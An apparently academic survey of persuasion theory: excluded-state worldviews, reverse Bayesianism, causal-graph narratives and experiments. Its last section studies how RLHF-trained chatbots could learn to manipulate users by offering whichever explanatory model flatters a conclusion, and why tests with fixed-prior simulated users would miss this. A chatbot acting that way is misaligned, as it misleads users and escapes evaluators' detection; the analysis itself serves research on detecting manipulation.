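In his published article, Galperti therefore allows the receiver to give the excluded states a small total probability but also makes him reluctant to take them seriously. The receiver changes his worldview only if the evidence would raise that total to a certain threshold. Suppose the total is 1% and the threshold is 5%. The evidence then has to be at least 5.2 times as likely under the excluded states as under his worldview, because:

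(0.05 ÷ 0.95) ÷ (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 5.2

The receiver's beliefs jump when the evidence reaches this strength. If the evidence is slightly too weak, he gives the excluded states a probability of just under 5%. If it is strong enough, he switches to his second prior. If the second prior gives the excluded states a total probability of 50%, the same evidence raises that to 84%.

Galperti assumes that as the initial probability falls, the threshold falls more slowly, so the evidence needed to cross it becomes stronger without limit. Under this assumption, a receiver who finds the other states almost impossible responds to the sender much like one who rules them out.

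### Dropping a worldview after unlikely news

Economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a different test in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012). His receiver has several priors and gives each a probability of being the right one. The receiver starts with the most probable prior and, when news arrives, checks how likely the news was under that prior. If the probability is above a threshold, he updates the prior by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, he uses the news to revise the probabilities of all the priors, then chooses the most probable one and updates it.

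Suppose the judge gives his own worldview 80% and the lawyer's prior 20%, and his threshold is 5%. The lawyer commissions a test that is positive in every $1 case and in one tenth of the $2 cases. Under the judge's worldview, a positive result has a probability of only 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%, so he reconsiders. Under the lawyer's prior, it has a probability of 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.1, or 41.5%. The revised weights are in the ratio:

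(0.80 × 0.03) : (0.20 × 0.415) = 0.024 : 0.083

He now assigns a probability of 78% to the lawyer's prior, so he adopts it and concludes that there is a 96% chance that the damage is $1. If his threshold had been zero, he would have kept his worldview and ordered a refund of $2.

News whose probability falls below the threshold makes the receiver reconsider his worldview, but he doesn't necessarily change it. If the judge had started out 95% sure of his worldview, he would have kept it, because it would still have had the larger weight after the positive result. Comparing weights also prevents him from changing his mind over irrelevant detail. A long report is improbable under any worldview, but it favours a new one only if it is more probable under the new one than under the old one.

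The threshold protects the judge from a rare and suspicious result, but not from the lawyer's best investigation. Result B has a 60% probability under the judge's worldview, so it gives him no reason to reconsider. The lawyer can hide the $1 cases from him by mixing them with enough cases the judge expects.

A positive threshold also has the drawback that the receiver may not carry out the plans he made for each possible piece of news. Galperti reports Ortoleva's result that the receiver always carries out such plans, which is called dynamic consistency, exactly when the threshold is zero. A judge with a positive threshold might plan to order $2 after a positive test, then order $1 when the positive result arrives. Galperti keeps the threshold at zero in his working paper because such reversals can occur even when the sender and receiver start with the same prior, and he wanted to study the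 effect of different worldviews.

### Keeping the old odds

Both theories leave open how the receiver's new worldview is related to his old one. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), propose a restriction. When someone discovers a new possibility, the relative odds of the old ones should stay the same:

new P(first state) ÷ new P(second state) = old P(first state) ÷ old P(second state)

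Reverse Bayesianism is named for the direction of the change. A Bayesian who rules out a state raises the probabilities of the remaining states without changing their relative odds. Here the receiver adds a state and lowers the probabilities of the others, again without changing their relative odds.

The judge initially thinks the damage is $0 with probability 70% and $2 with probability 30%. Suppose he comes to accept that it could also be $3 and gives this possibility 10%. His other probabilities must then fall to 63% and 27%, which keeps them in the ratio of seven to three. Galperti considers this restriction reasonable because each state is a complete description of what might be true. Learning that $3 is possible gives the judge no evidence about whether $0 or $2 is more likely if the damage isn't $3.

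A sender can't change how such a receiver weighs two old hypotheses against each other just by mentioning a third. If the lawyer wants the judge to favour $2 over $0, she needs evidence that distinguishes between them. If the receiver breaks the rule, mentioning a third hypothesis could be enough. For example, a politician might suggest an outlandish explanation for a scandal so that a less outlandish one looks more likely than before.

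People may follow the rule quite closely. *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments in which participants faced events they had not foreseen. Their beliefs did not depart systematically from the rule, although they made familiar mistakes in ordinary Bayesian updating.

### How much probability the new possibility gets

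None of these theories determines how probable the new state should be. Galperti and Ortoleva take as given the priors that the receiver might adopt, and Karni and Vierø restrict only the odds among the old states. The judge could assign $3 damage a probability of 1% or 90% without breaking Karni and Vierø's rule.

The difference can decide the case. Suppose the lawyer persuades the judge that $3 damage is possible, without producing any evidence. If the judge keeps the old odds, he will order a $3 refund once he gives that possibility a probability of at least about 41%, because $0 then has no more than 70% of the remaining 59%. Below that, he orders nothing, as before.

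Once the evidence has ruled out both old states, what the lawyer can get depends on how the judge divides probability among the new ones. His second prior makes $1 four times as likely as $3, and this ratio determines how many $1 cases she can assign to result C. The table shows what she could get under other ratios.

| How likely $1 is relative to $3 in the second prior | $1 cases behind result C | Average refund |
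|---|---|---|
| Eight times as likely | 5 | $1.75 |
| Four times as likely | 10 | $1.80 |
| Equally likely | 40 | $2.10 |

The order in which the receiver considers new possibilities also matters. Galperti extends the theory to a receiver who considers several worldviews in a fixed order and stops at the first one that the evidence allows. Suppose the judge will consider $3 before $1. The lawyer can then put all the $1 and $3 cases behind result C, and the judge will be certain each time that the damage is $3. The average refund rises to $2.10. If he considers $1 first, he will conclude that the damage is $1 whenever the evidence allows it. The lawyer then has to reveal the $3 cases separately and hide all the $1 cases behind result B, which reduces the average to $1.70. The sender's task is therefore easier when the receiver considers what she wants him to believe before he considers the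 alternative.

### What happens when someone names a possibility

In Galperti's main theory, the judge understands what $3 damage would mean but is sure that it did not happen. A receiver may instead be unaware of a possibility until someone mentions it. Galperti suggests that his theory can cover this case if the receiver keeps his worldview after hearing the possibility described, as he might if he suspects that the sender made it up or wants evidence first. But if he accepts the possibility as soon as he hears it, the sender faces an ordinary Bayesian who considers every state possible. Psychologists have studied how people judge possibilities that someone names, though usually ones they had not ruled out.

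Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to estimate how often various problems would cause a car not to start. The problems appeared as branches of a diagram, including a weak battery, a faulty fuel system and a last branch for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram gave the last branch about 8%. Others saw a diagram without three of the named branches, so their last branch should have received about 47% because it now included the removed problems. They gave it only 14% and divided most of the missing probability among the other branches they could see. Experienced mechanics also adjusted too little for the missing branches.

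Tversky and Koehler (1994) built a general account of such results in *Support Theory*. They propose that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and:

P(A rather than B) = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

People usually find less support for a general description than for its parts combined, because naming the parts brings them to mind or makes them seem more important. In one study, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

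Doctors also judge a group of diagnoses more probable when more of them are named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a patient with abdominal pain to physicians. When the list named two possible diagnoses, the physicians gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. When it named three more, those three and "none of the above" received 69% in total, although together they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

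Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking* that naming atypical examples of a category can make the category seem less likely rather than more. People judged death from disease less probable when the question listed pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, which are less typical causes of death, before adding "or any other disease". A sender who illustrates a broad suspicion with atypical examples may therefore weaken it.

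Fox and Clemen (2005) propose in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people start by dividing probability equally among the possibilities on a list, then adjust too little for what they know. A new hypothesis added to a list of two would then start with a probability of about one third, however weak the case for it. They found that the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis showed it too.

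These studies support the claim that a sender can make a possibility seem more likely by listing it. They are weaker evidence about people who have firmly ruled it out. The participants always had a category for other problems or causes, so they had allowed for possibilities the list omitted. They also had no reason to distrust whoever wrote the list, whereas a judge may wonder why the lawyer has suddenly brought up $3.

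### Exploiting a mistake that stays in place

A receiver's worldview can be mistaken even if it excludes no state, and then no evidence from the sender will force him to replace it. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2024) studies a receiver who knows how common each of two features is but wrongly treats them as independent.

In their example, a company that cares only about profit is considering a new factory. It asks a consultant for a recommendation, but she cares only about whether the factory is sustainable. Of 100 such projects, 30 are sustainable and profitable, 35 are sustainable but lose money, 10 are profitable but unsustainable, and 25 are neither. The company knows that 65% of projects are sustainable and 40% are profitable. It multiplies these figures and concludes that 26% are both, though 30% are.

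The company follows the consultant's advice if it thinks a recommended project is at least 50% likely to be profitable, so she designs her investigation to meet that threshold. If the company had the correct prior, she could recommend every sustainable project and half of the 10 that are profitable but unsustainable. Of the 70 recommended projects, 35 would be profitable. But the simplistic company thinks 39% of projects are sustainable and lose money, and only 26% are sustainable and profitable. To persuade it, she has to recommend the profitable but unsustainable projects 93% of the time.

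| | Consultant gets the decision she wants | Company makes the profitable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Company has the correct prior | 95% | 60% |
| Company treats the features as independent | 91% | 64% |

The company benefits from its mistake here, because the consultant has to give it more reliable advice about profit. Senkov and Kerman prove that the receiver benefits from his simplistic worldview exactly when it makes him underestimate how often his interests coincide with the sender's. The company underestimates this because it underestimates the share of projects that are both sustainable and profitable, and the share that are neither. A receiver who overestimates how often their interests coincide will not benefit and can end up worse off.

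The consultant and the lawyer both exploit a false worldview, but only the lawyer can overturn one with evidence. The company considers every kind of project possible, so no recommendation surprises it, and it keeps using the wrong prior. The consultant would do better if she could explain how sustainability and profit are related, but her reports describe only the project in question. In this case, the explanation would leave the company worse off even though it would be true.

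## Persuading with causal stories

Senders often explain how facts are related by claiming that one thing causes another. A receiver who accepts such a story may change his mind about what to do, even if he already knew every correlation behind it.

### Reading the same data through different graphs

A causal graph represents such a story as variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. Three variables in a row can form three kinds of graph, and each implies certain patterns in the data. In the table, holding B fixed means comparing only cases in which B has the same value.

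| Graph | Name | Are A and C correlated? | Are they correlated with B held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | Chain | Yes | No |
| A ← B → C | Fork | Yes | No |
| A → B ← C | Collider | No | Yes |

The collider is the least intuitive of the three. *Choice with Competing Models* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2025) explains it with an example in which B is the sum of A and C. Among observations with the same B, a larger A must come with a smaller C, even if A and C are otherwise unrelated.

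*Causal Narratives* (Charles and Kendall, 2025) gives the example of a parent who hears that social media causes depression in teenagers. Suppose a survey covers 100 teenagers, 50 of whom have parents who ban social media. Half of those with a ban are depressed, as are half of those without one. Only the 25 teenagers who have a ban and are not depressed stay off social media. (These proportions come from one of Charles and Kendall's experimental datasets.) In the true graph, ban → social media use ← depression, a ban has no effect on depression.

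The parent has heard a different story, the chain ban → use → depression. To predict what a ban would do, he combines the effect of bans on use with the apparent effect of use on depression:

P(not depressed | ban) = sum over levels of use of P(not depressed | use) × P(use | ban)

Half of the teenagers with a ban stay off social media. None of the 25 teenagers who stay off is depressed, while a third of the 75 users are free of depression. The parent therefore predicts that a teenager with a ban has a 1/2 × 100% + 1/2 × 33% = 67% chance of avoiding depression. Without a ban, every teenager uses social media and the chance is 33%, so a ban appears to double the chance of avoiding depression.

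A third story has the ban and social media use each affecting depression directly, as in ban → depression ← use. The parent now treats use as unaffected by the ban:

P(not depressed | ban) = sum over levels of use of P(not depressed | ban, use) × P(use)

A quarter of all teenagers stay off social media. Under a ban, those who stay off are not depressed and those who use it anyway all are, so he predicts that 25% × 100% + 75% × 0 = 25% of teenagers would be free of depression. Without a ban, he predicts between 37.5% and 62.5%, depending on what he assumes about teenagers who stay off voluntarily, since the survey contains none. So he now expects a ban to do harm.

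The parent's figures all come from the survey and are correct, but only the graph determined which ones he combined. He could have avoided both mistakes by directly comparing teenagers with and without bans.

### Stories that promise the most

Eliaz and Spiegler (2020) use causal graphs in *A Model of Competing Narratives* to explain why political disagreements last. In their theory, a narrative is a graph that connects a policy to an outcome through a selection of other variables. *Narratives in economics* (2021) gives the example of trade policy → imports from China → employment. A rival politician might put a different variable in the middle or rearrange the arrows. Pat's broker could invent the percentages in her model, but here the percentages come from long-run data once someone has chosen the graph.

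People in this theory adopt the combination of narrative and policy with the highest predicted payoff. The parent would choose the chain, as long as a ban is only a small burden to him, because it predicts a 67% chance of avoiding depression. The true graph predicts only 50% and the collider at most 62.5%. A receiver who judged by fit would choose the true graph, because neither of the others can reproduce the proportions in the survey.

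The policies people adopt also change the data, which can allow opposing narratives to persist. Ambuehl and Thysen illustrate this with two narratives about masks during the Covid-19 pandemic: the true one is that masks reduce transmission, and the false one is that they have no effect. When most people wear masks, case numbers are low, and the false narrative is appealing because it implies that they will stay low without masks. When few people wear masks, case numbers are high, and the true narrative becomes more attractive because it implies that wearing masks will reduce them.

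Suppose the disease does harm worth 10 if nobody wears a mask and 4 if everybody does, with harm falling steadily in between, and wearing a mask is a nuisance worth 1. People who believe the true narrative always expect a total loss of 5 if people wear masks. Those who believe the false one expect to suffer only the current level of harm if people stop wearing them. If 90% of people wear masks, that level is 4.6, so the false narrative gains followers. If 50% do, it is 7, so the true narrative gains followers. The two are equally attractive when 83% wear masks, or 67% if the nuisance doubles to 2.

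Both narratives persist no matter how much evidence accumulates. *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (2022) extends the theory by replacing Eliaz and Spiegler's single representative citizen with several social groups, which a false narrative can unite in a coalition.

### Choosing which variables to reveal

Eliaz and Spiegler explain which stories prevail without giving any one sender a strategy. Burkovskaya and Starkov instead study a sender who wants to convince a receiver that one variable causes another. She knows the true causal graph. She can reveal as many of its variables as she likes and propose a graph that connects them, but she can't falsify the data. The receiver sees exactly how the variables he knows about are distributed, so she can't exploit chance patterns.

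The receiver checks whether the sender's graph is consistent with the data, meaning that the two agree on which pairs of variables are independent, both in general and with any of the other variables held fixed. A naive receiver accepts any consistent graph. A sophisticated receiver accepts a causal claim only if it holds in every graph that is consistent with what he can see.

In Burkovskaya and Starkov's main example, a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA will raise his earnings, though it has no effect on them. Ability and social skills make people more likely both to take an MBA and to earn well, and job experience also raises earnings. The employee knows only that people with MBAs earn more. If he is naive, the school just has to claim that the degree is the reason. If he is sophisticated, he will object that high earners may be the ones who choose to take MBAs.

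The school answers with the slogan "Experience + MBA = More Pay!", which draws his attention to experience. An invented example shows why the slogan works. For simplicity, suppose ability is the only common cause. Of 80 employees, half are able and half are experienced, and the two are unrelated. Three quarters of the able employees have an MBA, compared with a quarter of the others. Everyone who is able or experienced has high earnings, and nobody else does.

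| Employees | With an MBA | Without an MBA | Share with an MBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experienced | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| All inexperienced | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Experienced with high earnings | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Inexperienced with high earnings | 15 | 5 | 75% |

MBAs and experience are unrelated among all employees but correlated among those with high earnings. This pattern indicates that earnings is a collider, meaning that MBAs and experience both affect it. If high earnings led people to take MBAs, experienced employees would have more MBAs, because they earn more. They don't, so the employee rules out that explanation. The only graph of the three variables consistent with these facts is MBA → earnings ← experience, and even a sophisticated receiver accepts it.

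The pattern arises because inexperienced people with high earnings are all able, and able people tend to have MBAs. The employee can't see ability, so he credits the degree.

### When one or two variables are enough

Experience helps the school because it affects earnings and is unrelated to MBAs. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that a single variable of this kind always lets the sender establish a causal link from one of two correlated variables to the other, unless the true causation runs the other way. The link can be entirely false, as it is here.

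If the causal link is real, the sender can also use two other variables to show it. Suppose an MBA did raise earnings, and that a scholarship lottery and the distance to the nearest business school affected earnings only by changing people's chances of getting one. The lottery and distance would be unrelated across the whole population but correlated among people with MBAs, so both must be causes of getting an MBA. If earnings were also a cause, distance would be unrelated to earnings. The two are correlated, so getting an MBA must affect earnings.

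Without suitable variables, the sender may have to reveal many variables, or may be unable to persuade a sophisticated receiver at all. She can never convince him that a true causal relationship runs the other way. Whatever she reveals, at least one graph with the true direction remains consistent with the data, so he can't rule it out. For example, trade unions have long advertised the higher wages of their members. If high wages actually lead workers to unionise, this can persuade naive workers that unionising raises wages, but not sophisticated ones.

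Burkovskaya and Starkov show that, for a class of true graphs that includes the MBA example, the sender does best to claim a direct link between cause and effect, without explaining how one produces the other. In the MBA example, the school gains nothing by describing what students learn.

### Why a link is harder to remove

Now suppose the employee asks his employer to pay for the MBA. The employer knows that it is worthless and tells him that ability affects both education and earnings. If ability were the only common cause, this would be enough to convince him. In the invented figures, all able employees and half of the others have high earnings, both with and without an MBA, so the correlation disappears once the employee compares people of equal ability.

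In Burkovskaya and Starkov's example, however, social skills also matter. People with MBAs still earn more than equally able people without them, and the employee still takes this as evidence that the degree works. Although the school needed only one variable to create this link, the employer must reveal every common cause to remove it.

The same difficulty may help false beliefs about immigration and crime persist. Burkovskaya and Starkov cite causal studies that find no effect of immigration on overall crime. But immigrants often settle in cities and poorer areas, which produces a correlation between immigration and crime. A receiver in their theory stops believing that immigration causes crime only after learning about settlement patterns, local economic conditions and every other common cause. A study that removes the influence of these causes without identifying them would not convince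 him.

This last implication is probably too strong, because in the theory nobody can intervene to produce new data. A person who accepts a randomised trial as proof can give up a false causal link without hearing a list of common causes. The asymmetry should therefore matter most where a trial is impossible.

A sender may find it easier to replace one false link with another than to remove it. If the employer speaks before the school does, he can tell the employee about a lottery for MBA scholarships. The lottery is unrelated to earnings in general but correlated with them among people with MBAs, so the employee concludes that high earnings lead people to get the degree. This conclusion is also false, but it stops him from wanting an MBA.

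The order in which the senders speak also matters. Once the employee has heard about the lottery, the school's campaign fails, because no graph of MBAs, earnings, experience and the lottery is consistent with the data. If the school speaks first, revealing the lottery doesn't help the employer, who then has to reveal both ability and social skills. Burkovskaya and Starkov contrast this advantage of speaking first with Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, in which a later sender can win with a model that fits slightly better.

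A receiver keeps his existing graph as long as he can extend it to any new variables. True data can't contradict a graph that merely leaves out some steps, so he keeps such a graph. But if new data contradict any part of his graph, he discards all of it. A sender can use this against a naive receiver who is right about the link she cares about but wrong about another. She disproves the wrong link, and once he discards his graph, she offers him one that reverses the link he had right. Burkovskaya and Starkov call this "persuasion by nitpicking".

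### Receivers who don't suspect hidden variables

The school's false claim succeeds because the employee assumes that he can see every relevant variable. The collider pattern rules out earnings causing MBAs, but not a hidden common cause, which is what actually produced the figures. An employee who considered that possibility would conclude only that earnings do not lead people to take MBAs. Even the sophisticated receiver therefore guards against just one mistake, confusing cause with effect. He also doesn't consider the school's motive for bringing up experience.

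Burkovskaya and Starkov defend the assumption by arguing that hidden causes can explain anything. A receiver who always allowed for hidden causes could attribute any pattern to God's will or a conspiracy, and it is unclear how he would choose between such explanations.

They suggest a compromise in which the receiver assumes a hidden cause only when the visible variables can't account for the data. The school could still mislead such an employee, because a graph without hidden causes fits the data it shows him. But if he learned about both experience and the lottery, he would realise that something unseen must affect both MBAs and earnings, and he would work out the correct graph without knowing what that hidden cause was.

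Greater suspicion would also narrow the gap between creating a belief in a causal link and removing one. An employee who always remembered that something else might explain the correlation would be harder to convince that the MBA works, and the employer would have less of that belief to undo.

### An experiment with supplied stories

Charles and Kendall tested whether causal stories change what people do. Participants saw a table with 16 equally likely rows, each showing a choice (blue or green), a symbol and an outcome (on or off). The proportions matched those of the 100 teenagers, so the choice had no effect on the outcome. Participants used a slider to set how often to choose blue. They earned a dollar if the outcome was on, minus a cost that rose as the slider moved away from 50%, so the best setting was 50%.

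Participants then read a piece of advice. In the chain version, they read that one symbol appeared only with blue and that the outcome was always on when that symbol appeared, so they should choose blue more often. In the collider version, they read about a different pattern, also real, and were advised to choose green. Someone who calculated correctly would choose 75% if they believed the chain and between 22% and 41% if they believed the collider.

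Among 1,527 online participants, the average setting was 18 percentage points higher after the chain story than after the collider story. The theory predicts a gap of at least 34 points. Results were similar in a smaller sample of 103 students at the London School of Economics. In another dataset, shown to 500 people, green was the better choice and the best setting was 25%. Many participants still chose more than 50% after hearing the chain story.

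Some participants were just following advice. Charles and Kendall also showed the chain story with data that did not contain the pattern it described, and 47% of the online participants still moved in the recommended direction. The average setting after the chain story was only 7 points higher when the data did contain the pattern. But when they excluded everyone who had followed the baseless advice, the gap between the chain and collider stories remained about the same.

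Participants had often formed a causal story before they received one. Only a quarter initially chose a setting close to 50%, while half leaned towards blue, as the chain implies, and a quarter towards green. A story that agreed with a participant's first choice had little effect, but an opposing one moved the average setting by 21 points, whichever way the participant had leaned. When Charles and Kendall asked other participants to write advice for later ones, about half of the advice described a causal relationship that did not exist, and some of it misled its readers. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers can't come up with models themselves, but participants in this experiment did.

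When participants heard two stories, their average setting usually fell between the settings for each story alone. In a treatment that asked them directly how likely each story was to be true, 92% gave each some probability. In Aina and Schneider's bag experiment, by contrast, many people relied entirely on one model. Charles and Kendall's direct questions about each story may have encouraged people to take both seriously.

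### An experiment with competing advisers

Ambuehl and Thysen gave people better tools for checking a causal story. In June and July 2025, 414 participants at the University of Zurich each chose which of two advisers to follow. Each adviser had a causal graph linking an investment, a payoff and two other variables, and recommended how much to invest. Participants could open up to 18 charts showing how any two variables were correlated, alone or with a third held fixed, but received no instructions on how to use the charts to test a graph.

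In 14 of the rounds, one adviser had the correct graph. The average participant chose that adviser 10 times, compared with the 7 expected from guessing. Ambuehl and Thysen estimate from the pattern of choices that about 60% of participants checked graphs against both kinds of correlation, 24% used only some of this information and 17% used none. Even the first group carelessly picked the wrong adviser about one time in ten. Tripling the stakes did not improve performance.

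Participants mostly looked for contradictions between a graph and the data instead of estimating the best investment. They opened a median of only four charts per round and tended to pick charts on which the two graphs disagreed. In three further rounds, both graphs were wrong, but one contradicted the data less often. About 60% to 70% of participants chose that graph.

These results support Burkovskaya and Starkov's assumption that even naive receivers reject inconsistent graphs. They do not show whether people insist on ruling out every rival graph, because Ambuehl and Thysen left out pairs of graphs that the data could not distinguish.

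The experiment also tested Eliaz and Spiegler's assumption that people follow the narrative that promises the most. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a survey, points out that this is equivalent to judging each narrative by its best possible outcome, and describes the theory's accuracy as contested. Only about 4% of Ambuehl and Thysen's participants appeared to choose this way, while 18% chose the option whose worst possible outcome was better.

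Far more people chose the attractive promise when Ambuehl and Thysen withheld the graphs and charts. In this part of the experiment, following one adviser typically paid 72 Swiss francs if he was right and 18 if his rival was right. Following the rival paid 48 if the rival was right and 42 otherwise. Fewer than 10% of participants chose the first, riskier option when they saw the payoffs laid out this way.

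A causal model normally presents the figures differently, because it predicts what each plan would pay if the model itself were true. The first adviser then promises 72 francs from his own plan and 42 from his rival's, while the rival promises 48 from his own plan and 18 from the first adviser's. About a third of participants now followed the first adviser, whose figures both look better. They risked getting only 18 francs, but that figure appeared only in the rival's forecast. When one option was better whichever adviser was right, about a quarter still chose the worse one in this format, so Ambuehl and Thysen attribute these choices to confusion instead of hope. Politicians also describe what their own and their opponents' policies would do if their own account were true, so hopeful narratives may win support through this confusion even if few voters deliberately choose the policy with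 the best possible outcome.

Ambuehl and Thysen's participants rejected many false graphs, whereas Charles and Kendall's often acted on stories that their data contradicted. The chain story implies that choosing blue goes with a better outcome. Charles and Kendall's participants could have disproved this by counting rows, but they may have found that harder than reading a chart. They could also compromise between stories by setting the slider in the middle, and they had less reason to be careful, since even the most extreme setting in the first dataset cost only 17 cents on average.

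How willing people are to look at the data probably matters as well. When Ambuehl and Thysen ran pilot versions online, more than 80% of participants did not open a single chart.

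## Why a simulated user with a fixed prior misses this influence

Developers train many chatbots by collecting people's ratings of answers, building a reward function that predicts those ratings, and adjusting the chatbot until its answers score well. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that, without other constraints, this method gives a chatbot an incentive to gain approval by any means, including manipulation.

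Researchers can look for this problem by training a system on simulated people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) studies systems that choose content for users and gives one reason to use simulation. Nobody can observe a real user's true preferences, but researchers set a simulated user's preferences and can check their measurements against them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) applies the approach to chatbots built on large language models (LLMs). It finds that even if very few users give feedback that a chatbot can exploit, training may still teach it to manipulate those few.

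A test with simulated users can reveal only influence that those users are susceptible to. One obvious design is a Bayesian user with a fixed prior. The designer sets the user's hypotheses, prior and likelihoods at the start, and the user changes beliefs only by Bayes' rule. A chatbot would gain nothing by trying model persuasion on this user, so training would not reinforce the attempt and the test would find no problem.

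### What Bayes' rule does not allow

Bayesian updating cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis or model whose prior is zero. Suppose the simulated user's prior allows only for a good fund or a bad one, and the chatbot suggests that the manager invented the returns. The simulated user has no hypothesis for fraud, so it must ignore the suggestion or treat it as a sign that the fund is bad. Giving fraud a tiny prior hardly helps. If the prior is one in a million, the evidence must favour fraud by about a million to one before its probability reaches one half.

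The designer could instead put fraud, and several models of how returns arise, into the prior from the start. But then the user has already taken them into account, and a mention of one adds nothing. If her priors for states and models are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

P(state, model | signal, message) ∝ P(message | state, model, signal) × P(signal | state, model) × P(state) × P(model)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If the user thinks the chatbot was equally likely to mention a model whether or not the model is right, the first factor is the same for every combination and cancels out. But people often respond differently, as they did in the studies where naming a car fault or a diagnosis made it seem more probable.

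Finally, the averaging rule applies to the simulated user, so with two possible signals, if one raises her belief, the other must lower it. This restriction doesn't apply when a sender offers conflicting models to someone who adopts whichever one fits best.

### An example with two models

Suppose a user gives a fund a 60% chance of being good. She will see a year of either high or low returns. The chatbot offers her two models. In model A, good funds do well, so high returns have probability 0.9 if the fund is good and 0.1 if it is bad. In model B, good funds give up returns now for growth later while bad ones chase quick gains, so the two probabilities are reversed.

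After a plus, the fit of model A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the fit of model B is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. A best-fit selector adopts A, and her belief that the fund is good rises to 0.54 ÷ 0.58, or 93%. After a minus, the fit of A is 0.42 and the fit of B is 0.58, so she adopts B and her belief again rises to 93%.

After a plus, a Bayesian who gave the models equal weight beforehand raises the weight of A to 58% but still puts the chance that the fund is good at 60%. That chance is 93% under A and 14% under B, and 0.58 × 93% + 0.42 × 14% comes to 60%.

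She averages the two models into one. With equal weights, the probability of a plus is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for a good fund and also 0.5 for a bad one, so she treats the year's returns as a coin toss. Other weights produce other single models. If she gives A a weight of 80%, the probability of a plus is 0.74 for a good fund and 0.26 for a bad one.

| Simulated user | Belief after a plus | Belief after a minus | Bayes-consistent? |
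|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only model A | 93% | 14% | Yes |
| Bayesian, equal weights | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Bayesian, 80% weight on A | 81% | 35% | Yes |
| One-stage updater, equal weights | 54% | 54% | No |
| Best-fit selector | 93% | 93% | No |

The one-stage updater averages the two models' answers without considering which model the signal supports, and becomes less confident whatever happens. The direction of the inconsistency is therefore a clue to which rule a user follows.

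A chatbot that earned more when users thought well of the fund would gain 33 points from the best-fit selector by offering both models, but nothing from the Bayesian with equal weights. The same models would backfire on a best-fit selector who started at 40%, because her belief would fall to 7% after either signal. Training on such users would therefore also reward a chatbot for finding out what someone believes before choosing its explanations.

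### Giving the user a prior over models

The Bayesian in the example already has a prior over models, and a longer list would not make her beliefs inconsistent. Aina proves that Bayes-consistency is the only restriction that Bayesian updating places on a set of posteriors, one for each signal. Any set that satisfies it could have come from a single model, with likelihoods given by:

P(signal | state) = posterior for the state × weight of the signal ÷ prior for the state

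For example, the user with 80% weight on A expects a plus with probability 0.548, and 0.81 × 0.548 ÷ 0.6 gives the 0.74 that her mixture implies. A designer who adds models to the prior can change how far each signal moves the user, and over many signals the user can learn which model predicts best. But no prior over models can make her more confident after every signal she thinks possible.

The designer would also have to list every model in advance, whereas a chatbot can compose an explanation that nobody listed. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) partly solves this problem. It describes a person who is unsure how her signals arise and remains Bayesian over an enlarged set of models. As in Ortoleva's theory, rare signals prompt her to reconsider, but unlike his receiver, she does not replace her prior. However, a surprising observation triggers her reconsideration, while in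 model persuasion a proposal from somebody else can be enough.

### Treating an explanation as testimony

One could defend the fixed-prior user by arguing that an explanation is itself evidence. If a chatbot usually offers the right model, a Bayesian should give more weight to whichever model it offers. This defense is strong because such a user can show the same pattern as a user who adopts the best-fitting model.

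Suppose the user gives A and B equal weight and believes the chatbot will offer the right one 75% of the time. She sees a plus, and the chatbot offers A. She raises A's weight to 75% before using the signal, so she gives a plus a probability of 0.7 if the fund is good and 0.3 if it is bad. Her belief that the fund is good rises to 0.42 ÷ 0.54, or 78%. If she sees a minus and the chatbot offers B, the same calculation gives 78%.

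Now suppose the chatbot always offers the model that makes the fund look good, A after a plus and B after a minus. The user ends at 78% either way, although she has a fixed prior and applies Bayes' rule correctly. By her own calculation, her beliefs still average to her prior of 60%, because she wrongly expected the chatbot to offer the unfavourable model 46% of the time. That model would have lowered her belief to 39%, and 0.54 × 78% + 0.46 × 39% is 60%.

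The two kinds of user need different protection. If the trusting Bayesian learned how the chatbot chooses its explanations, she would ignore its choice and return to 60%, but a best-fit selector who learned the same thing would stay at 93%, because her calculation never relied on trusting the chatbot. Developers who tested only trusting Bayesians could wrongly conclude that a warning label solves the problem.

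Aina and Schneider's bag experiment is good evidence that trust does not fully explain this influence. Participants saw both robots' proposals whatever colour of ball the computer drew, so a proposal was no evidence that the robot was right. Even so, half of the pairs of beliefs were inconsistent.

### Why a single belief is not enough

Somebody who moves from 60% to 93% confidence that a fund is good could be following Bayes' rule exactly. Her odds have risen from 1.5 to 13.5, which fits a model where the signal is nine times as likely for a good fund as for a bad one. Someone with a different prior could also reach 93% by using a different model. Similarly, *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) concludes that, in its framework, any beliefs that explain a finite set of choices could have come from Bayesian updating, so choices alone cannot show whether people update that way.

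To tell the two apart, a tester has to know what the same person would have believed after each of the other signals. Even if she reaches 93% after both a plus and a minus, the result is conclusive only if she thought that nothing else could happen. Suppose she also thought that regulators would close eight out of every nine bad funds and no good ones, a threat that works like the annulment in Aina's election example. The fund's survival to report a year's returns then raises her belief that it is good to 93%, whether those returns are high or low. A closure, to which she gave a probability of 36%, would have lowered that belief to zero.

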